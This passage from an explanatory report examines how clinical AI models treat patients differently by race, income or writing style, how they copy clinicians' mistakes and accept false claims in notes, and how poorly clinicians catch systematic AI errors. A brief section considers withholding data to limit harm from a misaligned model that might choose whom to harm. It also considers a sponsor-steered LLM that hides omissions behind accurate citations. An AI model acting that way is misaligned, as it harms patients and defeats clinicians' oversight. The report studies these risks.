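All nine models sometimes changed their advice when only the patient's background changed. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. It puts the rate of mental health recommendations for LGBTQIA+ patients at six to seven times the rate for other groups. The ratio alone doesn't show how many patients this would affect, since a rise from 1% to 7% would affect far fewer than a rise from 10% to 70%.

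Some of these differences could be medically justified. A doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere else to recover. But a patient's sexuality is no reason for a psychiatric evaluation after a sprained ankle, and the review found nothing in clinical reasoning or guidelines to support the differences. Extra care can also burden the patient, because an unnecessary evaluation takes time and stays on the record.

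### Why deleting a label may not remove its influence

Deleting a label such as race from patient data keeps a model from using it only if nothing else in the data reveals it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. On data from outside the training set, the models reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

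The team then looked for an explanation and found that body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, barely better than chance. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray predicted race almost as well as the whole image. The team therefore found no single feature or region that a hospital could blank out.

Race may be harder to predict from some kinds of medical image than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) used ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately at other hospitals but predicted race poorly. The researchers concluded that the models had predicted race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the training data. Such a model could still treat the groups differently, at least in the hospital whose data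 it was trained on.

Chest X-rays also contain clues to a patient's insurance. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that a model predicted insurance from them with an AUC of 0.70, and suggests that the model was estimating age from the edges of bones and joints. Age is a good predictor of insurance in the United States, where most people over 65 have Medicare.

Even an unreliable clue to deleted information can preserve part of a bias. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 60% of the patients it classes as well insured and 40% of the others. If it has everyone's insurance status, the gap between the two groups is 20 percentage points. If the hospital deletes the status and the model infers it correctly for three-quarters of each group, it recommends scans for 55% of the well insured and 45% of the rest, which leaves a gap of 10 percentage points.

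Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to detect race, and a model trained to recommend treatment may never use it. But their results show that X-rays contain information about race, so a hospital that deletes race from the record and still gives the model the X-ray can't assume that race has no effect on the recommendation.

### When deletion harms patients

Some labels, such as a patient's sex, change what a measurement means. Doctors calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. An eGFR that stays below 60 suggests kidney disease. Women have less muscle on average, so the same creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. Under the 2021 American equation, a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL at age 60 gives an eGFR of about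 69 for a man and about 52 for a woman. A model that had the creatinine level but not the patient's sex could recommend a dose for the woman that is meant for healthier kidneys.

Using race in the same calculation is much more controversial. Older equations raised the estimate for Black patients. *Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations* explains that the correction came from studies in which people of African ancestry generally had higher creatinine levels.

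Critics argue that the correction made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, and so delayed their care. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. If the correction adds 15% to the estimate, a patient with an uncorrected eGFR of 18 qualifies, but a Black patient with the same blood result gets 20.7 and has to wait until the disease is worse.

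Critics also object to the racial category itself. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, a consensus statement from two Brazilian medical societies, notes that the race correction does not account for people who identify as multiracial or decline to state their race. Staff may also assign a race based on skin tone or hair.

Defenders of the race correction worry that without it, estimates for Black patients will be too low. Oncologists use eGFR to set chemotherapy doses, so a low estimate can lead to a lower dose than the patient could tolerate. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues covering ten cancer drugs and 340 Black patients from early-stage trials. Without the race term, 61% to 163% more patients would have needed a dose adjustment or been ineligible for treatment, depending on the drug. For some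 drugs, the recommendation changed for as many as 18% of patients. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* adds that a lower estimate can affect whether someone may donate a kidney or have a scan that requires drugs unsuitable for people with advanced kidney disease.

In 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function. The national transplant network required the race-free equation for assessing transplant candidates from July 2022, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Some specialists considered removing race an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought the yes-or-no race variable lacked scientific merit. The European federation of clinical laboratories opposed the change.

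Both sides point to real harms. Overestimating kidney function can delay a transplant, and underestimating it can make a chemotherapy dose too low. The simulation probably overstates the second harm because it used the 2009 equation with the race term deleted, whereas researchers fitted the 2021 equation without race from the start.

A second blood test can make the choice of whether to include race less important. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* describes equations that estimate kidney function without race, using cystatin C, a protein the kidneys filter, either alone or with creatinine. With other models too, if a label is useful only as a sign of a physical difference, a hospital can measure that difference and supply the measurement instead.

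### Insurance and income

A drug that a patient can't afford won't help, so financial information can improve a recommendation. If the data shows that a patient has no drug coverage, a model can suggest a cheap generic version.

In the *Nature Medicine* experiment, however, income affected more than the choice between equivalent treatments. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those described as low-income. The patients had identical symptoms and therefore the same medical need for a scan.

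The effect of these labels depends on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese LLMs and found that income, insurance, sex and ethnicity were the main sources of bias. One of them, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often than insured ones.

A hospital could keep most of the benefit by separating the medical decision from the financial one. The model would first recommend tests and treatments without financial data, and a pharmacist or social worker would then look for an affordable way to provide them. If the patient couldn't afford any version of the plan, the clinician would have to reconsider the medical decision.

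### Free text

Clinical notes and patients' messages contain information that forms have no field for, such as how a pain has changed, who is at home to help and what the patient wants. Their wording can also convey the writer's attitude. Writing that a patient "claims" to be in pain expresses more doubt than writing that the patient "reports" it, and a model may pick up the difference.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) measured how much style alone can affect the medical advice LLMs give. The researchers took 61 cases of cancer patients asking a question and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each in nine ways that left the medical facts unchanged. The changes included adding typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, and hesitant or dramatic language, and swapping or removing references to gender. Four LLMs, including GPT-4, answered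 every version. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource.

The team also repeated the original messages to account for random variation in the answers. Altering the messages changed the advice about managing at home in about 7% more cases than repeating them did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 13%, but even extra spaces changed it in 6%. On average, the alterations resulted in about four more patients in every 100 being advised to manage at home when they needed care.

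The models' overall accuracy on these questions did not change, so a hospital that checked only the average would have missed the problem. Women were also more likely than men to be wrongly advised to stay at home. Removing references to gender did not solve this. When the researchers had each model infer the patients' gender from the remaining text, they found similar gaps between the patients it classified as women and those it classified as men.

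In a second experiment with 1,333 diagnostic cases, Gourabathina and colleagues found that removing gender lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 to 9 percentage points, even though they had excluded conditions where gender matters. Adding extra spaces lowered it by a similar amount, so the loss may come from the editing itself. If so, a hospital could make a model less accurate just by cleaning up its input.

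The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may handle untidy text better. An LLM also rewrote the messages for four of the nine changes and classified all the answers, so some of the measured shifts may come from its mistakes. Dramatic language, unlike extra spaces, could be informative, because a patient who calls a pain unbearable may be sicker than one who calls it annoying.

### The treating clinician's opinion

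Clinicians often tell a model what they suspect before asking for its advice. Their opinion can be valuable because they have examined the patient and the model has not. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this opinion affects the model's answer in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They ran each of 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times, using 21 configurations of eight LLMs.

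The models received each case in three forms. The first contained only the case, and the second added an expert's list of possible diagnoses and sensible next steps. The third added a misleading list that omitted the correct diagnosis and included steps an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis each time.

With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of this gain probably came from copying, since the list contained the answer. With the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell 29.8 points, while one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro showed no decline.

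A model can keep the right diagnosis and still repeat a harmful next step, so the small average loss understates the danger. Of the steps that clinicians had rated potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one run, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. The average across all models was 32.1%. Discarding any step that appeared in half of a model's runs or fewer cut this to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had proposed.

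This copying weakens the model's agreement as a check that clinicians might otherwise trust. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right in 80 cases out of 100. A model working independently agrees in 70 of those 80 cases and in 5 of the 20 where the doctor is wrong. When the two agree, the diagnosis is right in 70 out of 75 cases, or 93%. If the model simply repeats whatever the doctor suggests, they agree every time and the diagnosis is right in only 80% of cases, the same as without the model, though the agreement may make the doctor more confident.

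Lopez and colleagues suggest asking a compliant model for its own view before giving it the clinician's opinion. They also found that adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted being unsure removed the harm done by the misleading list, which had reduced GPT-5's rate of including the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The models still benefited from good advice. But such prompts did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the potentially fatal steps, and one of them made it do so more often.

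A model that resists clinicians' wrong opinions may also resist their correct ones. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when a clinician argued for the correct one, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but when the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, they corrected a wrong one in just over a quarter of cases. If a hospital chose one of these versions for its independence, its doctors could seldom persuade it to correct a mistake.

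### Records of past treatment

A treatment history shows which drugs have failed, which caused a bad reaction and what the patient takes now. Without it, a model might recommend the drug that put the patient in hospital last year. But a history also records what earlier clinicians believed. Suppose patients at one hospital have a particular heart scan only after a cardiologist has decided on ablation. A model trained on that hospital's records could learn to recommend ablation to anyone who has had the scan. Its recommendation would look like an independent opinion but would only repeat the cardiologist's decision.

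Patient histories also contain mistakes. Another study by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, tested how often LLMs accept false medical claims. The team sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how two physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One false recommendation was to soothe a bleeding, inflamed oesophagus with cold milk. The researchers also tested the models with health myths from social media and with invented scenarios.

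*Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts. The prompt asked them to look for incorrect information, so a model that was only summarising a note might let even more errors through. The models were more likely to accept a claim endorsed by a senior clinician and less likely to accept one described as widely believed.

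Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* quotes Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, as saying that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and Reddit posts does not quite prove this, because the two sets contained different claims. Cold milk for a sore oesophagus, for example, is more plausible than rectal garlic, one of the social media myths. Putting the same false claim in both kinds of text would separate the effect of format from that of content.

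GPT-4o was the most resistant model in this study, accepting only 10.6% of the false claims, yet it was the most easily misled by clinicians in Lopez and colleagues' experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. Here the models had to look for errors, whereas Lopez and colleagues showed them a clinician's diagnosis and plan and then asked for their own. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that LLMs do not reliably resist flawed medical requests even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that scores well at spotting errors will ignore them when it writes a treatment plan.

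### Privacy, fairness and limiting harm

Hospitals withhold data from AI models to protect privacy, to treat patients fairly, or to limit the harm a misaligned model can do. People often confuse these aims because each can lead a hospital to delete the same item. Privacy is about who learns something about the patient. Someone can lose a job over a leaked HIV test even if every treatment recommendation was perfect. Fairness is about whether patients with the same need receive the same care, and a model can treat patients unfairly without revealing anything about them. Limiting harm is about what a model could do with the information if its aims were wrong. Such a model would be dangerous even if it harmed equal numbers of rich and poor patients and their data stayed secure.

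Protecting patients' privacy and limiting the harm a misaligned model can do are separate aims, and a measure that serves one may do nothing for the other. Removing names from full medical records makes patients harder to identify, but a misaligned model can still use everything else in the records to choose whom to harm. Sending a patient's name with a single test result limits what the model can do but reveals who the patient is.

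Protecting privacy can conflict with checking for fairness. For example, an American hospital might use an outside company's model to recommend ablation. The hospital hides insurance status from the model so that it can't favour the patients who bring in the most money, and deletes insurance status from its own file of the model's recommendations to protect privacy. But the model infers insurance from age and address, and recommends ablation to 30% of well-insured patients and 20% of poorly insured patients with the same symptoms. Staff who review the file for fairness can't find this gap unless someone has kept a record of each patient's insurance status.

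The hospital could store insurance status separately and let only a small audit team link it to the recommendations. The team could then make the comparison without revealing insurance status to the model or the company. This would not fully resolve the conflict, since the hospital would still hold sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse.

Privacy can also conflict with patient safety when a hospital chooses a model. The hospital may prefer a small LLM that runs on its own computers, so that no records leave the building. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted fewer than 25%. The more private model might therefore be more likely to repeat an error from a patient's notes.

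Limiting harm can also be unfair. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, a cautious hospital stops relying on the AI for patients over 75 before it stops for younger ones. If the AI turns out to be aligned, the oldest patients will have missed its benefits because of their age.

A hospital can learn a good deal about these risks by testing each kind of data before giving it to a model:

| Data | Benefit | Risk | Test before exposing it |
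|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological data | Shows the patient's condition and likely response to treatment | Devices may misread some groups, and images may reveal race or insurance | Compare readings with a more accurate method in each group, and try to predict the withheld labels from the data |
| Demographic labels | Help to interpret measurements and estimate risk | The same symptoms may lead to different care | Change only the label, after specialists have decided where a difference would be justified |
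| Insurance and income | Help to find affordable care | Poorer patients may get fewer tests, and a model could favour profitable patients | Change only the financial status and see whether the tests or treatments change |
| Free text | Gives context, symptoms in the patient's words and preferences | Style and typing errors may change the advice | Reword the text without changing the facts, and repeat the original to measure random variation |
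| Clinician's opinion | Adds findings from the examination and expert judgement | The model may copy mistakes and appear to confirm them | Compare answers with no opinion, a correct one and a misleading one |
| Past treatment | Shows failed drugs, bad reactions and current medicines | The model may repeat earlier decisions and errors | Add a false recommendation to a test record, and separately remove signs of decisions already made |

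## Whether clinicians notice systematic error

Testing a model beforehand will miss some errors, so hospitals also count on clinicians to reject bad recommendations. The European Union's AI Act also expects people to oversee AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare. But a systematic error is a pattern across many patients, and clinicians see patients one at a time. In experiments, physicians have often missed such a pattern even when they had all the evidence needed to find it.

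### Automation bias and reasonable deference

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis. It also affects the care of atrial fibrillation. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing the condition. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

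A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from software is not necessarily biased. Suppose a system picks the better treatment for 90 patients out of 100, and a doctor working alone picks it for 80. If the doctor can't tell which ten recommendations are wrong, the sensible policy is to follow all 100. The doctor shows automation bias when they accept a recommendation despite having evidence against it, such as a kidney test that rules out the suggested drug.

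This policy misses more correct treatments when the system's errors are systematic. Suppose ten of the 100 patients have kidney disease and all ten wrong recommendations are for them. Without the system, the doctor would choose correctly for eight of the ten. Following the system for everyone still gives 90 correct treatments, but following it only for patients without kidney disease gives 98. To gain those eight, the doctor has to notice which patients the errors affect.

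Researchers can separate good deference from bad by recording what clinicians would have decided alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was wrong and the LLM was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. Always deferring would have given rates of 100% and 0%, so these physicians used some judgement, but they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that the LLM contradicted.

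Clinicians can also trust a system too little, as the physicians in the NOHARM study did when they left an LLM's good suggestions out of their plans. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify independently. This is a particular concern for treatment recommendations, because nobody can observe the treatment effect in an individual patient.

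### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice from their own patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience imagined treating an invented disease with a drug still in development. An AI had labelled 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient in turn, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

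The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In each group, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

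The physicians followed the labels in both experiments. In the first, they treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. In the second, they treated 78% and 37%. The patient numbers below follow from these averages, for 30 patients with each label:

| Experiment and label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment | Average rating | Correct rating |
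|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, low sensitivity | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 51 | 50 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians distorted the evidence they saw by treating one group more often. In the first experiment, a typical physician saw about five more recoveries among patients labelled highly sensitive, but only because more of them had received the drug. The extra recoveries seemed to confirm the label. In the second experiment, both groups had the same total number of recoveries, but the physician saw the drug followed by a recovery 16 times in one group and 8 times in the other, which could make the drug seem more effective in the first group.

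The physicians also had little chance to see what happened without the drug. In the first experiment, a typical physician left untreated only three of the patients labelled highly sensitive, too few to estimate how many would have recovered anyway. Both average ratings for the highly sensitive patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A physician who ignored the untreated patients would also have given a rating of about 70. If the physicians did this, they mistook an outcome for a treatment effect, as described earlier for risk models.

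In the second experiment, the more often physicians had treated a group, the more effective they tended to think the drug was for that group. In the first experiment, this was true only for patients labelled as having low sensitivity. Vinas and colleagues note that this pattern can't prove that treating more patients caused the higher ratings, because a physician who already believed in the drug would also have used it more.

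Some of the trust in the labels may have been reasonable. In each physician's sample, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points between the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups. A physician who assumed that someone had validated the AI might want more than 60 patients before rejecting it. The rating of 47.2 in the second experiment is harder to defend. Those patients were labeled low-sensitivity and the drug did nothing for them, so the label and the outcomes both indicated a weak effect or none.

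In a hospital, the two kinds of mistake would harm patients differently. When the drug worked, physicians withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity. Treatment would have raised their chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so six or seven more of them would have recovered. When the drug did nothing, giving it too often to patients labelled highly sensitive would have exposed them to any side effects and perhaps delayed a treatment that worked.

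Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real care. They recruited the physicians through an online survey platform and relied on them to report their profession honestly. The physicians had no patient histories or test results and could only treat or not treat. They saw the label before deciding, and nobody told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Real clinicians have more information to help them catch an error, but they rarely get such clear feedback. A cardiologist may wait a year to learn whether an arrhythmia has returned, and see many other patients in the meantime.

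The experiments also can't show that the physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI, since every label did. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among lay volunteers who weren't told that the labels came from an AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The problem may therefore be how people use advice in general, in which case distrusting only AI would not solve it.

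### Do explanations expose the error?

An explanation of a model's recommendation might help clinicians spot an error without waiting for outcomes. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that clinicians who can see which attributes influenced a recommendation can judge whether they make medical sense. They expect this to work mostly for systematic errors, because random errors are much harder to identify. They give the example of a model that appeared to recognise high-risk patients at Mount Sinai hospital from their X-rays, but had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive care patients. It performed far worse at other hospitals. An explanation that pointed to the machine would have revealed the mistake.

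Researchers found that a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective. They caught this because they could read the rules of a similar model and had time to study them. A clinician on a ward usually has only one recommendation and a few minutes to consider it. This difference is a good argument for giving explanations to the people who examine a model before its release.

A randomised experiment across 13 American states tested whether explanations help clinicians in that position. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, then six with it. The AI gave its standard predictions for three of the six and systematically biased predictions for the other three. Half of the clinicians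 also saw explanations based on the patient's chest X-ray.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations (percentage points) | Change with explanations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by about 11 points, much more than standard predictions raised it, and explanations recovered only about 2 of those points. That recovery could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

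Based on these averages, an AI that gave no explanations would make clinicians less accurate overall if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased in this way. With explanations, the limit would be about a third. So explanations may be worth having, but they would not make a biased model safe. The experiment tested diagnosis, where clinicians can check an explanation against the image, and they may have nothing so concrete to check it against when an AI recommends a treatment.

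Sánchez gives several reasons why explanations disappoint. Many are approximations that a second program computes after the model makes its prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it. Different methods can also produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may make clinicians trust a model more without helping them tell its good recommendations from bad ones.

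*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a study of treatment decisions. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with both the dose and an explanation. The researchers measured how far each choice was from an expert panel's recommended dose and asked the clinicians to rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

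| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation made the clinicians clearly more confident, but the further improvement in their doses was small enough to be due to chance. They also saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

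He and colleagues then replaced the explanations in ten cases with nonsensical ones, without telling the clinicians. The combined benefit to accuracy and confidence shrank and in some cases reversed, with junior doctors the most affected. The researchers conclude that poor explanations can do harm. But they left the recommended doses unchanged, so the decline could also have come from doctors who noticed that an explanation made no sense and sensibly rejected the good dose that came with it. The test was too small to show how often either happened.

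An LLM's citations can have a similar effect. Before deciding whether to change their answers, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged whether each cited source supported what the LLM had said. Some physicians who had answered correctly then saw a wrong answer from the LLM. When they judged that none of its sources supported the wrong answer, they kept their correct one in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they judged that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8%).

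Trusting an answer with a supporting source was reasonable on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, the LLM was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Supporting sources also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice. They accepted it in 76.9% of cases with such a source and 34.0% without one. But they also abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

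The study can't establish how much of this the citations caused, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive sources. A physician who was already unsure may have been more inclined to see a source as supportive. The 34.8% figure also comes from only 23 decisions.

Checking sources is even less useful when the system's aims are in doubt. Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its alerts. An LLM that relied on a sponsor's preferred guidelines could cite a real document for every recommendation, and a clinician who checked would find the citations accurate. To detect the influence, the clinician would have to know which other documents the LLM had left out.

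### Experience and training

Experienced clinicians are somewhat protected from wrong recommendations because they have more knowledge to check them against. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

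| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested them only on correct suggestions would have seen little difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong in over half of those cases. The size of the effect in real screening is unknown because the researchers invented the suggestions, made them wrong far more often than a working product would be, and had the radiologists rate images that did not affect any patient's care.

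Experience may help less when the AI's error is an omission. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, also described by Sánchez, the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to flag was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers may have taken the absence of a flag as reassurance. If the same happens with treatment recommendations, clinicians could easily miss the omissions that made up most of the LLMs' severe errors on NOHARM.

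Experience in a specialty also differs from experience in judging evidence. Radiologists have spent years learning to read mammograms, so they can look at the image again. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had to compare recovery rates across 60 patients, a task that clinical work gives them little practice in, and their results resembled those of lay volunteers. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors trained in clinical research might do better, but did not test this.

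AI training does not reliably prevent the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to measure automation bias in physicians using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). NEJM Clinician reports that 44 of them worked through six invented cases and could consult the model if they wished, which about 70% did. Half received error-free advice. The researchers inserted serious mistakes into the advice for the others, in three of the six cases according to Sánchez, and these physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

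The physicians knew about AI errors and were free to ignore the model, so the result is discouraging for hospitals that plan to rely on a training course. But every participant had taken such a course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Regular use of AI may also erode the skill clinicians need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, the endoscopists found growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. A different mix of patients could also explain the decline, and nobody has shown that any loss of skill lasts.

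### Warnings about error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested such warnings in three experiments. None of the participants were recruited as clinicians. In the first experiment, 175 university students classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most pictures but was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

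Students who read before starting that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the misleading pictures. Those who read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who read nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29%. The two messages contain the same information, but only the one saying 20% were wrong produced a statistically clear improvement over no message, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The message about errors did not make the students less accurate when the AI was right.

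The students who read nothing estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either of the other groups' estimates. Yet they followed its wrong advice the most. They had noticed that the AI made mistakes but did not apply this knowledge to the pictures the AI got wrong.

In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online saw either a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, or no warning. Those who saw the warning misclassified about 17% of the misleading pictures, compared with about 30% for the others. After the researchers switched the AI off, participants kept repeating its mistake, at rates of roughly 14% with the warning and 28% without it. In a third experiment, participants who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than a group that never had the AI's help.

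These results probably overstate how well warnings would work as a safeguard in medicine. The participants could see the correct answer by comparing two colours, whereas a doctor warned about errors in treatment recommendations may have no way to find them. Repeated warnings may also lose their effect, and the task, at about 14 minutes, was too short to show this.

Warnings about specific cases may work better than general ones. In a randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other LLMs. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other physicians. However, the traffic light depends on the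 other models recognising the error. If all three had learned the same mistake, they could give a harmful recommendation a green light.

### Describing a finding instead of prescribing an action

The wording of a system's output can also change how strongly it influences clinicians. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians to respond to eight invented calls to a crisis hotline. Each call described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

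Some participants had no AI advice. Others had advice from either an unbiased model or one trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive (a recommendation to call the police) or descriptive (a warning of possible violence).

Without AI, the clinicians showed no measurable bias. With prescriptive advice from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For example, if they called the police for 30% of white men, they would call the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The other participants were about equally susceptible, so clinical experience offered little protection.

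With descriptive flags from the same biased model, neither difference was statistically significant. The model's prescriptive advice to call the police nearly tripled clinicians' odds of doing so, but its flags of risk did not raise them. This is good evidence that flags have less influence than prescriptive advice, but weaker evidence that they eliminate bias. Only 79 clinicians saw the biased flags, and the results for race are compatible with anything from a moderate bias against white men to a bias as large as the one produced by the prescriptive advice.

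Flagging a risk instead of recommending an action also weakens good advice. When the unbiased model told clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so rose by a factor of 2.74, compared with 1.57 when it only flagged a risk. A hospital that switched to flags to protect against a biased model would therefore lose some of the benefit of an accurate one.

A description of a patient can still imply a treatment decision. The labels in Vinas and colleagues' experiments described patients' sensitivity to the drug without telling physicians to prescribe it, yet the physicians followed them. Telling a doctor that a patient has a high risk of stroke would leave more room for judgement, but the doctor would have to work out whether the treatment would reduce that risk.

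### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another suggestion is that clinicians make their own decision before they see the AI's. In Sánchez's description of good reliance, the clinician also treats the AI's output as one more piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. This is a proposal, not an experimental finding.

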